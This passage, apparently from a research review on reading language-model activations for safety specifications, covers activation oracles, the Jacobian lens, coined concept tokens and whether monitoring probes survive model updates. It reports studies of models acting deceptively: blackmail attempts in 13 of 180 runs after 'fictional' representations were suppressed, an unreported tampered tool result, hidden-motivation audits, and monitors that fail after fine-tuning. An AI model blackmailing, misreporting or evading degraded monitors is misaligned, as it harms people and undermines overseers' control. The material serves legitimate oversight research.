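The score is the share of rivals that the true account beats, with ties counting as half. Some rivals sound wrong even to a judge with no evidence, so Denamganaï repeated the test with explanations from other conversations to get a baseline. The gain is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the right explanation covers:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

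For Qwen, the score was 0.615 and the baseline 0.563, a gain of 0.052 out of a possible 0.437, or about 12%. If every true account had eight alternatives, these scores would mean the judge chose correctly about 32% of the time with the right explanation and 22% with the wrong one.

| What the judge read | Gain | Gain with the true account paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation, Qwen2.5-7B | 12% | 12.5% |
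| Explanation, Gemma-3-12B | 26% | 25% |
| Transcript of the conversation | 99.7% | 92% |

The explanations were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from. When the alternatives were true accounts of other conversations, the judge scored 0.857 with Qwen's explanations. We would expect this from the training, because the loss rewards text that identifies an activation and doesn't require the text to rule out false descriptions. Replacing the explanations with an activation oracle's answers to "Describe this text" produced a gain of 19% on Gemma. People don't normally use an oracle this way, so the figure probably understates what a specific question could achieve.

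The comparison with the transcript makes the translation look worse than it is. Denamganaï kept only rivals that another judge had rejected after reading the transcript, which pushes the transcript's score towards 100%. More importantly, a single activation may not hold every detail of the conversation that the judge needed. A linear probe on the same activations gained only 17%, and only 5% with paraphrased accounts.

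A second experiment addresses this objection. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion. In half the cases, the model had switched to the hinted answer, and in the other half it would have given that answer anyway. The two kinds of transcript look alike, so only a run without the hint shows whether the hint changed the answer.

Here the activations contained information about whether a hint had changed the answer. Given one case where it had and one where it hadn't, a linear probe ranked them correctly 72% to 73% of the time for Qwen and 76% to 87% for Gemma. The hints that changed answers always pointed to wrong options, so a probe might have detected wrong hints instead, but Qwen's probe still reached 84% on one set of questions that ruled this out. The 465 explanations for Qwen and the 630 for Gemma described the question and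 its topic, and none mentioned a hint. Text from the oracle didn't help much either.

Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on a newer Qwen model and found that the explanations' performance on it stopped improving early in training. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done under a different prompt. Denamganaï's probes make this less likely, although the two studies read activations at different points. Both results come from small models, and Denamganaï looked at only one position in each prompt, so explanations of activations at other positions might have included the hint.

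### Confidence and blind spots

A supervisor could tolerate some wrong answers if the reader indicated which ones to doubt. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledged that their oracle often guesses and was not trained to express uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared ways to measure an oracle's confidence on the secret-word task, with 6,000 samples for each of four oracles.

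The simplest way to measure an oracle's confidence is to ask it for a number from 0 to 100. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time and was right 22% of the time, so its stated confidence was wrong by 78 percentage points on average. A second way is to sample 20 answers and use the share that agree. The third way requires a list of possible answers. A program calculates how likely the oracle is to write each of the 20 candidate words and picks the most likely one. The last three columns of the table give the chance that a random correct answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, so a score of 0.5 means the confidence is no better than chance at telling them apart.

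| Oracle for | Correct, free answer | Correct, chosen from list | Written number | Agreement of 20 samples | Chosen from list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The list helps because nearly all the wrong free-form answers were words such as "secret" or "password", which were not on it. In a third to a half of those cases, the oracle still gave the right word the highest probability of any on the list, so its written answer left out information it had. However, the list always contained the right word. An auditor looking for an unknown goal has no such list, and this method would pick a candidate even if all of them were wrong.

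An oracle can also fail to name a concept that is clearly present in the activations. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained oracles on the activations of models that were hiding one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon". An oracle trained on the "leaf" model became worse at finding "leaf" than at finding other words. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models hiding a different word and 35% for oracles trained on models hiding the same word.

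The first figure shows that the information was in the activations. Probes could also recover the word inside the oracles that failed to write it, and removing part of the oracles' fine-tuning in the middle layers partly restored the answer. Plausibly, the oracle learned to ignore "leaf" because it was present in every training example but was hardly ever the answer. The effect was much smaller for models that had learned to refuse questions about their word, and all of these models were versions of Qwen3-8B. Even so, an auditor who fine-tunes an oracle for a particular model could make the oracle miss whatever that model always represents. An oracle's failure to mention harm is therefore poor evidence that the model isn't representing harm.

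### Forming hypotheses and judging compliance

These readers are most useful when somebody can check what they suggest. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which an AI auditor had to find the hidden motivation of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Without access to the training data, auditors succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one. Even a method that usually fails can be worth using if a success gives the auditor something to confirm. This advantage may shrink as models get better at reading transcripts. Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3-8B could identify an essay writer's native language better from explanations of its own activations than from the essay, but a much stronger model did better from the essay alone.

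Researchers can also use explanations to compare conditions. According to Anthropic, explanations showed signs that Claude suspected a test on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that such a percentage doesn't measure how strongly the model believes it is being tested. They took explanations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of them showed suspicion. They flagged two of 50 real coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The topic had triggered the flags, just as a user's desperation can activate the "desperate" vector.

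Counting any mention is especially risky for a rule about harm. Suppose each explanation has a 1% chance of wrongly mentioning harm, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false mention in 50 explanations is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%$$

Requiring the claim to recur at neighbouring tokens would reduce false alarms but could miss something the model represents only briefly. Reading every token takes a lot of compute. At 500 tokens per explanation, a 10,000-token transcript produces five million tokens of text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider much longer transcripts impractical.

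The explanations are not reliable enough to decide whether a model has met a specification. Suppose the rule is that an assistant must report tool results accurately and must not deceive anyone. In one of Anthropic's tests, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a calculation whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The transcript alone shows that it broke the first part of the rule. The explanations suggested that the model had calculated 491 before it used the tool, and a separate method for tracing the influence of features supported this. They also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave the wrong report. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. That may be right, but the explanations alone can't rule out deception, so deciding whether the model broke the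 second part would take further experiments.

A developer who wants to use an activation oracle to enforce one term can ask it a fixed question, such as "Is someone hurt?", and compare the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no". The oracle then works as a classifier, and the developer can measure its error rate on labelled cases, including unusual ones, as with any probe. That error rate would be the evidence for relying on the oracle, and the evidence would be just as strong if the answers were "0" and "1".

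## Handling concepts that have no human word

An activation reader can only produce descriptions in human words. If a network groups situations in a way that no word describes, the reader's text and any rule that uses the nearest word can only approximate that grouping. Knowing how much of a model's internal state corresponds to words helps in judging how often this matters. Researchers at Anthropic published a way to estimate this in July 2026.

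### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the parts of an activation that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. Changing an activation slightly at layer $\ell$ also changes the activations in the final layer, at the same position and at later ones. A Jacobian is a table of these sensitivities. The researchers averaged it over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

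$$J_\ell = \underset{s \le u}{\mathrm{average}}\ \frac{\partial\, h_L(u)}{\partial\, h_\ell(s)}$$

Here $s$ is the position of the change, $u$ is the position where its effect appears, and $L$ is the final layer. Multiplying an activation $h_\ell$ by $J_\ell$ estimates its typical effect on the final layer. The model's own output matrix $W_U$ then turns the result into a score for every token:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

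The functions "norm" and "softmax" only rescale the numbers. The readout is the set of highest-scoring tokens. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the readout in the middle layers included "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" component for the "ant" component, the model answered 6 instead of 8.

Because the lens averages effects over prompts, it can miss an important concept whose effect on words depends heavily on context. As an invented example, suppose that increasing one number in the activation by 1 raises the score for "pain" by 3 in one prompt and by 1 in another. The average is 2, so the lens links that number to "pain". If increasing a second number by 1 raises the score by 4 in one prompt and lowers it by 4 in the other, the average is 0. The lens then doesn't link the second number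 to "pain", even though its effect is larger in both prompts.

### The part of a model's state that has words

Each token has its own lens vector. Gurnee and colleagues call the combinations of a few lens vectors (usually at most 25) the J-space. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

It matters more than that share suggests. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers computed a vector for each concept by a separate method and split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. They then replaced one part at a time with the corresponding part for a different item, scaling all the changes to the same size.

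| What they swapped | Share of the concept vector's variance | New item among the model's top five answers |
|---|---|---|
| The lens vectors themselves | – | 88% |
| The part inside the J-space | 6–7% | 59% |
| The remainder | About 93% | 5% |

They also suppressed the J-space by removing the ten strongest lens vectors at every position, except those for words the model was about to say. When they did this across the widest band of layers, accuracy on two-step questions like the one about the spider fell almost to zero. The model's summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Performance barely fell on classifying sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), reports that the model still wrote fluently. Accuracy on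 arithmetic problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps.

The small share also matters for safety. In 180 runs of a test that tempts the model to blackmail an executive, Sonnet 4.5 never did. After the researchers removed the lens vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it tried to in 13 of 180 runs.

At least some of the other 90% of the variance represents concepts that people have words for. In another test, the model broke lines of text at the right width without any number appearing in the readout. When the question asked for the number of characters in a line, numbers did appear, and changing them changed the answer. The same change had no effect on where the model broke lines. The model evidently used a character count, which is a concept with an ordinary name, in both cases. Most of the sparse autoencoder features outside the J-space concerned syntax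 and bookkeeping, which linguists and programmers can also describe.

The lens also limits which concepts can appear in the readout. It has one vector per token, so a concept whose name takes more than one token can't appear as a single entry. "Prompt injection", a trick that hides instructions in text a model reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and a person has to combine them. Gurnee and colleagues have early methods for longer phrases. A list of words also leaves out how they relate, so "robot", "worker" and "hurt" could describe an injured worker or a damaged robot. Finally, some readouts make no sense to the researchers. These could include concepts that no human word fits, but the researchers can't tell whether such readouts are noise, concepts without a one-token name or something they failed to recognise.

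### Coining a word

Researchers can invent a word for a concept that lacks one. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that machines and people have different concepts and need new words to communicate. They accept that a long description in existing words might capture any concept, but a single word is easier to reuse and combine with others. A new word also discourages researchers from assuming that a model's concept of "sentiment" matches their own.

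Their method adds a token $w$ to the model's vocabulary and trains only its embedding $E_w$, the starting list of numbers that the model looks up for that token. The rest of the model stays frozen, so it behaves exactly as before unless somebody uses the new word. The training data consists of prompts $x$ that contain $w$, each with a preferred response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$:

$$\min_{E_w}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(x, y_c, y_r)\big]$$

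The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the model favours the preferred response, so $w$ comes to mean whatever distinguishes the two.

For length, the researchers took requests to "ensure" that a response had, say, 600 to 1,000 words, and replaced "ensure" with the new token. Google's Gemma model never met the limits on the instructions they tested when the request said "ensure", but many more of its responses did with the new token.

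To produce training data for the diversity token, a stronger model wrote several different responses to each instruction, and training favoured each new response over the previous one. Gemma was then tested on guessing a secret number from 1 to 9. Without the token, it tends to guess 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses its chance of having found the number was only about 20%, close to the maximum of 2/9 for guessing only two numbers. Random guessing reaches 69% after ten guesses. With the token, Gemma's guesses were much more varied.

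English already has words for length and diversity, so these results show that a trained token can control a model better than an ordinary word can, but not that it can capture a concept people lack. A third experiment comes closer to showing that. Gemma scored its own responses, and the researchers trained a token to separate the highest-scoring from the lowest-scoring. Responses averaged 3.8 out of 5 when the prompt asked for them to be "extremely" the new word, and 3.2 when it asked for "extremely not". Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" the new word, Gemma refused, saying the recipe might be unsafe. This is consistent with its scoring, which often ranked refusals lowest. Gemma also followed "not" in front of the token without any training on that combination. But the ordinary word "good" might have produced a similar gap in scores, so the token may add little to what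 "good" already means.

A specification could use such a token, and the model would respond to it. The people bound by the specification would have a name for the concept but no explanation, so they would have to learn its meaning from examples.

### Learning a concept from chess positions

Chess offers a good test of whether people can learn concepts that have no human word. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became far stronger than any person by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for concepts that strong players did not have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters who had all won world championship titles.

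They were mainly interested in concepts that explain a plan, not just a single position. For each concept $c$, they looked for the simplest direction $v_{c,l}$ at layer $l$ that met a set of constraints:

$$\min \lVert v_{c,l} \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that the concept constraints hold}$$

This penalty pushes most entries to zero, as in a sparse autoencoder. The constraints define the concept. For a plan, they cover a sequence of positions and draw on the moves AlphaZero explores when it searches ahead.

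The researchers then kept a direction only if it passed two filters. The direction had to contain information found in AlphaZero's representations of its own games but not in its representations of human games. It also had to be teachable, meaning that it helped a second AI agent, which did not already know the concept, with a chess task. The researchers then chose positions that illustrated each concept. In one position, most players would attack on the king's side by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1 so that it can move its pieces to the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps its advantage.

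After studying AlphaZero's moves, all four grandmasters got better at finding the moves it would choose. Their comments also suggested that they understood its plans. This is encouraging, but a comparison of four people before and after training can't show exactly what they learned. A player might also improve just by learning to distrust the obvious capture. Because the study filtered concepts for teachability, it provides no evidence about concepts too strange to teach. Chess moves can also be checked reliably, since programs play better than people, but there is no comparable way to check judgments about "harm".

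### Detecting that a concept is missing

People have to notice that a concept is missing before they can name or teach it. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) look for concepts whose relationship makes no sense until another concept is added. They imagine a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the North and South Poles. The traveller expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks and, lacking the concept of depth, is puzzled when a dive deep into the ocean brings both poles closer.

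Their measure compares the directions for two known concepts with an unnamed direction from a sparse autoencoder. An ordinary cosine would count every difference between directions, including those with no bearing on the task. The researchers therefore weight the comparison by what affects the prediction:

$$\langle u, v \rangle = u^\top \bar{F} v, \qquad \bar{F} = \text{average of } p(1-p)\, g g^\top$$

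Here $p$ is the probability that an unrestricted network assigns to the outcome, and $g$ lists how strongly its output responds to each number in the activation. The average covers cases near the boundary between the two possible answers.

Let $Z$ be the weighted cosine between the two known concepts, and $S_1$ and $S_2$ their weighted cosines with the unnamed direction. The three are frustrated if

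$$\mathrm{sign}(Z) \neq \mathrm{sign}(S_1 S_2)$$

The score for the pair is the largest $|S_1 S_2|$ among the directions that frustrate it.

For example, the known concepts for a robot arm with a blade might be "close to the blade" and "in danger", with $Z$ equal to 0.4. If an unnamed direction has a cosine of 0.5 with closeness and −0.4 with danger, the product is −0.2. Its sign differs from that of $Z$, so the score is 0.2. The missing concept might be "the guard is closed", which lets people come close without danger, so a rule without it would stop the arm needlessly.

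The score needs careful reading. Three cosines from the same space constrain each other, and for a frustrated pair this implies

$$|S_1 S_2| \le \frac{1 - |Z|}{2}$$

The score therefore can't exceed 0.5, although Parisini and colleagues give its range as 0 to 1. More importantly, if $Z$ is 0.9, the score can't exceed 0.05. A low score is least reassuring for concepts that seem closely related, which may be the ones people are surest they understand.

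In 50 simulations of each kind of Earth, the scores were higher for the round one, while ordinary cosines did not differ between the two. The researchers then tried two real tasks, detecting sarcasm in headlines and telling gulls from terns. For sarcasm, they treated positive and negative sentiment as the known concepts and withheld the sentiment's intensity. Adding the withheld concept to the model reduced the frustration between the other two, and the same happened in the bird task. The evidence is thin, with a p-value of 0.0488 for each task from ten overlapping splits of the data. The researchers had also chosen concepts that they already knew would be frustrated, which is easier than finding an omission nobody suspected. Even when the measure works, somebody still has to interpret the direction it returns.

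### Xeno-interpretability

Intensity and depth are ordinary concepts once somebody thinks of them. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, consider concepts that might have no human equivalent even for someone with complete access to the model. If $M$ contains every distinction that a model represents and uses, and $H$ contains those that people can adequately relate to their own concepts, what remains is

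$$X = M \setminus H$$

They call the members of $X$ xeno-representations and propose three tests for a candidate:

- Researchers can find it reliably in a range of contexts.
- Changing it has a consistent effect on the model's computation or behaviour.
- Attempts to describe it in words give weak or unstable results, although the representation itself is stable.

Part of their case is a counting argument. Ten units that can each be on or off have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible states. Any set of these states counts as a property, so there are $2^{1024}$ properties, or about $10^{308}$. An alphabet of 50 symbols allows only about $10^{170}$ descriptions of up to 100 characters, so almost all the properties have no description that short. If the number of states is infinite, most properties have no finite description at all.

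The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that a network contains alien concepts, because ten light switches have just as many properties. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that most of these sets are not representations, and that only experiments can show whether a trained model has any xeno-representations. Researchers also could not use the three tests to find the properties that have no description. In this argument, descriptions can use mathematics and code, as in "the states in which this direction exceeds 3", and any representation that researchers can locate and measure has a description of this kind.

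Their argument that searches are biased toward familiar concepts is stronger. Probes need labels, steering vectors need contrasting examples, and researchers often judge even unlabelled features by whether a person can name them. Finding mostly familiar concepts with these methods is therefore weak evidence that a network has few others. But although the bias explains how researchers could overlook xeno-representations, it doesn't show that they exist.

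The paper reports no experiments, and its examples are hypothetical. One of them, the "echoid", makes words far apart in a text share a spelling feature, which is strange but easy to describe. The most relevant evidence comes from other studies. In one, researchers trained a network to map smells, for which many languages have few words, and the map also predicted how the receptors and brains of distantly related animals respond to them. In others, AI agents trained to cooperate developed codes that worked almost perfectly but that people could barely interpret. Networks can evidently learn useful structure before people have words for it, but neither example shows that people could not learn the concepts involved.

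### Artefacts and mixtures

A sceptic can reply that a feature that looks alien is just a product of the method that found it. Pierucci and colleagues themselves cite work by Menon and others on small models of formal languages, in which some autoencoder features matched properties that people could interpret but had little effect on the model's computation. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers trained the autoencoder. Features with no obvious meaning deserve at least as much suspicion as these interpretable ones.

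The third test for xeno-representations can't distinguish them from random noise, because noise also gets weak and unstable descriptions. Researchers should therefore rely on the other two tests. They should first train a second autoencoder from a different random start and check that it finds the same direction. They should then confirm on new data that changing this direction has a more specific effect than changing a random one by the same amount.

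A strange feature could also be a mixture of familiar ones. For example, a direction halfway between "wet" and "hand" is most active for pictures of wet hands, but also somewhat active for pictures of rain and of dry, gloved hands. Someone who saw only the rain and the gloved hands might find no connection between them.

However, any direction may be a mixture of familiar ones if the mixture can include enough of them. There are more lens vectors than dimensions in the activations, and Gurnee and colleagues note that the vectors may span the entire space. Calling a feature a mixture therefore explains something only if a few directions are enough. A researcher could rebuild the feature from, say, five named directions and check whether adding the rebuilt version changes the model's behaviour in the same way as adding the original. If it does, the feature probably needs no new concept. A failure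 would rule out only that set of five, since five other directions might work.

The chess study suggests that a mixture can still be new to people. Schut and colleagues found that AlphaZero's concepts often combined familiar chess ideas in ways that broke with traditional principles, and that even world champions could learn from them. So models can have useful concepts that people have not named, and people can probably learn some of them. None of these studies demonstrates a stable, influential concept that people cannot learn. Until one does, mixtures and artefacts are the more likely explanation for most strange features.

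### Writing rules without a name

A specification can often avoid the problem by limiting a measurable outcome, such as the force and pressure a robot arm applies, and it should do so wherever a suitable outcome exists.

Where none exists, a rule can identify the representation without explaining it. Suppose that entry 4,117 of an autoencoder becomes active shortly before the arm speeds up near people, and that removing the entry prevents this in new tests. A rule might then read:

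> If entry 4,117 exceeds 3.0, move at the lowest speed and save the recording.

The rule also has to name the model version, the layer and the autoencoder, because the number 4,117 doesn't identify an entry without them. Supervisors can study the saved recordings as the grandmasters studied positions. The engineer can then show them new recordings and measure how well they predict whether the entry is active. If they predict well, they have learned enough of the concept to name it and judge whether the rule should mention it. Otherwise, the rule may still reduce the risk, but nobody can say in advance which situations will trigger it.

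Removing the entry altogether could be dangerous. The arm might be speeding up to get out of somebody's way, in which case removing the entry would slow it down and cause more collisions. The engineer should test for both effects before deciding.

A specification can also protect against concepts that nobody has located. The engineer can train a second, simpler controller that uses only named concepts, and require the arm to stop whenever either controller outputs "stop". Disagreements between the two show where the named concepts fail to explain the arm's behaviour. If they disagree on 2% of 10,000 decisions, people have 200 cases to examine. Some of these will be needless stops, such as those caused by a rule that doesn't account for the blade's guard, and adding the missing concept should reduce them. The comparison won't reveal an unnamed concept that has so far led to the same decisions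 as the named ones until a new situation makes those decisions differ.

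## Keeping a specification valid when the model's concepts change

Any rule that depends on a term's counterpart in the network, such as entry 4,117 of an autoencoder, has to name the model version, because the engineer tested the link between term and counterpart on one model at one time. If developers train that model further, the counterpart can move, split or disappear. De Blanc called the extreme case an ontological crisis, in which an agent replaces its model of the world with a better one and its old goal may have no defined value in the new model. The agent can't plan until somebody or something resolves the crisis.

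### Carrying a goal from an old model to a new one

De Blanc proposed a method for comparing two models, each a small table. For each action $x$, the matrix $T^x$ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and the matrix $A$ gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The comparison is possible because the agent keeps the same sensors and motors. The method has three steps.

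1. Look for a translation $\phi$ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and a translation $\phi^{-1}$ that goes the other way. Despite the notation, they don't have to be exact inverses.
2. Choose the pair that lets each model simulate the other best. For example, translating a new state into old terms, applying the old model and translating back should give the new model's prediction.
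3. Score each new state $s$ by the average of the old scores, weighted by $\phi$:

$$U'(s) = \sum_i \phi(i \mid s)\, U(i)$$

The second step minimises the total mismatch

$$\sum_x \Big[ D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x \phi^{-1}) \Big] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \phi^{-1})$$

where 0 marks the old model, 1 marks the new one, and $D$ measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts another. (The formula printed in the paper has a slip in the last two terms, so this version follows the paper's text.)

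De Blanc tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent at first believes the corridor has four positions, then discovers that it has five. The best of ten searches matched the old ends with the new ends and split the new middle position almost equally between the two old inner ones. The right end kept its score of 1 and every other position scored 0, as most people would expect. De Blanc also observed that translating a state from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original, but the middle position comes back as itself only 28% of the time. A goal about the ends therefore survives the change much better than a goal about the middle would.

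The method also gives a score to states that resemble nothing in the old model. Suppose a robot arm's old model has three states, with scores of 10 when a person is away, 6 when they are near and 0 when they are touching the arm. The sensor reads "clear", "close" and "contact" in these respective states 99% of the time, and "error" the other 1%. A new model has four states, including "worn", because some workers now carry the arm on a harness, which blocks the sensor. To keep the arithmetic short, the table uses only the sensor term $D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi)$.

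| New state | Sensor readings | Best mix of old states | New score | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away | 99% clear, 1% error | Away | 10 | 0 bits |
| Within reach | 49.5% clear, 49.5% close, 1% error | Half away, half near | 8 | 0 bits |
| Touching | 99% contact, 1% error | Touching | 0 | 0 bits |
| Worn | 100% error | Any mix | Anything from 0 to 10 | 6.6 bits |

Every old state gives "error" 1% of the time, so every mix of them predicts the readings for "worn" equally badly, with a mismatch of $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits. The search still has to return some mix. If it returns "away", the arm will treat a blade beside its wearer's face as perfectly safe, and if it returns "touching", the arm will not work. Including the transitions might favour one mix, but that mix would still fit badly. De Blanc's criterion adds up the mismatches of all the states, so one bad state can go unnoticed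 in a large model. A developer should check each state's mismatch and reject the score if the mismatch is large.

De Blanc called the method ad hoc and noted that it takes too much computation for large ontologies. The method also requires both models to be written out as tables, which neural networks don't provide.

### Types of change

The philosophy thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) argues that this is several problems of different difficulty. In one group, the new model describes the same things in finer detail, as when physicists explained atoms in terms of smaller particles. Some of these changes are simple, but others leave two theories whose terms can't be translated into each other. In a second group, the level of detail stays the same but the context changes. For example, pointing a finger is neutral in one culture and very insulting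 in another. Similarly, a robot arm might have good reason to slow down when someone is near it in a factory, but not in a hospital ward where staff stand close to it all day. Pärnpuu also discusses goals whose terms turn out to refer to nothing, such as finding the sister of someone who has no sister.

Physics has examples of terms that survived a change of theory and terms that did not. Newton's momentum is mass times velocity, $mv$. In relativity it is

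$$p = \frac{mv}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. At 30 kilometres per second, roughly the speed of the Earth around the sun, the two differ by about five parts in a billion. At 90% of the speed of light, the relativistic value is 2.3 times as large. A specification that uses Newtonian mass to limit momentum therefore needs only one addition, the range of speeds it covers.

Many 18th-century scientists thought that heat was a fluid, called caloric, which flowed from hot objects to cold ones and which nothing could create or destroy. Physicists dropped the term because friction can produce heat for as long as someone keeps rubbing. A rule that limited the caloric flowing into a worker's hand could become a limit on heat, because its purpose was to prevent burns. A rule that a machine must conserve the world's caloric has no such replacement, and only its writer could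 say what it was for.

### Probes after fine-tuning

In 2016, Pärnpuu could still say that programmers avoided the problem by intervening manually. Developers now update models regularly, often without changing the probes that monitor them. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted linear probes for four concepts to two small language models, updated the models in up to twelve ways, and ran the unchanged probes on the new activations.

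The measure was AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random example of the concept above a random non-example. Quantisation stores a model's weights with less precision. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, which takes less compute than full fine-tuning. QLoRA does the same on a quantised model.

| Update | Probes that lost at least 0.05 of AUC | Probes left with an AUC below 0.70 |
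|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, three kinds | 1–3% | 0% |
| LoRA | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | 54% | 14% |

How often the probes got worse also depended on the concept. Over all the updates, 57% of the probes for private information lost at least 0.05, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for probes that separate unsafe requests from safe ones that look similar. Private information may be fragile because it depends on narrow details of the text, and some of the fine-tuning directly changed how the models handled it.

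A small drop in AUC can also hide a loss that matters in use. The high-stakes probes' AUC fell by a median of only 0.014, but with the alarm set so that 1% of ordinary inputs trigger it, the median probe caught about 12 percentage points fewer of the real cases.

These percentages are less precise than they would be if the 2,520 test results were independent. The fine-tuning results come from eight adapted models, plus merged versions that behaved almost identically, and each model was tested at many layers with repeated probe fits. The contrast with quantisation still held in both models.

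The information had usually moved rather than vanished. In a check of 42 cases, new probes fitted to the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a map from the new activations $h'_i$ back to the old ones $h_i$, for example by minimising

$$\sum_i \lVert h_i - (M h'_i + c) \rVert^2$$

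The old probe then takes $Mh' + c$ as input instead of $h'$. This repaired all 111 probes that needed it. Duan required a probe to recover only half of the loss to count as repaired, but the typical repair was nearly complete. For private information, the AUC returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* reports a similar pattern in small models during ordinary training. Probe accuracy fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps, and a map of this kind restored it in all nine cases. Rotating the activations recovered only about half of the lost accuracy, so the activations had changed by more than a rotation.

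The repair resembles de Blanc's method, since $M$ and $c$ translate new states into old ones and the probe corresponds to the old utility function. It also has the same weakness, because an activation unlike anything in the old model still gets a score. The repair requires the old model, or at least its saved activations on a fixed set of prompts. Without either, an engineer has to label examples again.

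### Steering vectors and autoencoder entries

Steering vectors transfer less reliably between versions of a model. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors that improve mathematical reasoning and measured how much they helped other versions, as a fraction of the gain each version got from its own vectors. For Llama 3.1 8B, the fraction was 0.74 when vectors from the base version were used in the instruction-tuned version, but only 0.28 in the opposite direction. For the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, vectors from the base version scored 0.55, while vectors from a specialised mathematics version scored −0.34, meaning that they made its performance worse.

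*Anchoring Refusal Direction* (Du, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tracked the direction that makes a model refuse malicious requests. The direction drifted during fine-tuning in all three models studied, most sharply in the first pass through the data and strongly in the deeper layers. Behaviour can also change while the direction stays in place. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) built steering into a model's weights and then fine-tuned the model. Fine-tuning reversed less than 1% of the edit in every run, yet the model's behaviour sometimes largely reverted. An engineer therefore has to retest the behaviour as well as the direction.

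Autoencoder entries can change a lot even when the activations seem stable. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, trained Gemma 3 1B on 2,000 examples of judging whether one sentence follows from another. In a late layer, the activations before and after training had a cosine of 0.96, but the entries of an unchanged autoencoder had a cosine of only 0.557. Two activations of equal length with a cosine of 0.96 still differ by 28% of that length, which can push many entries over or under their thresholds.

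How well a whole dictionary transfers from a base model to its fine-tuned version depends on the model and layer. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (2024) found that dictionaries transferred well for two models but failed for a third, Gemma v1 2B. *DLM-Scope* (2026) found that a dictionary trained on a base model worked on its instruction-tuned version at every layer except the deepest. Dictionaries transfer less well across long training. When *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) applied a dictionary from an early stage of Pythia-70m to the final model, the explained variance was −0.86, worse than always guessing the average. A rotation raised it to 0.73, compared with 0.91 at the stage where the dictionary was trained.

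How well a dictionary reconstructs a model's activations doesn't establish whether a particular entry still works. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a base model's dictionary explained only about half of the variance in the instruction-tuned version, but intervening on the chosen entries still flipped the result in all 30 test cases.

Training a new autoencoder after each update creates a different problem, since entry 4,117 may have no match in the new dictionary even if the update didn't change what the model represents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained large autoencoders on the same model from different random starts, and only 30% of the features were shared.

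### Moving to another model

A company may replace its model with one from another developer. Ordinary probes are useless there without a translation. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, moved probes between two models whose activations have the same number of dimensions, and the probes did no better than chance. They then described each input by its angles to a shared set of reference inputs $a_1, \dots, a_k$:

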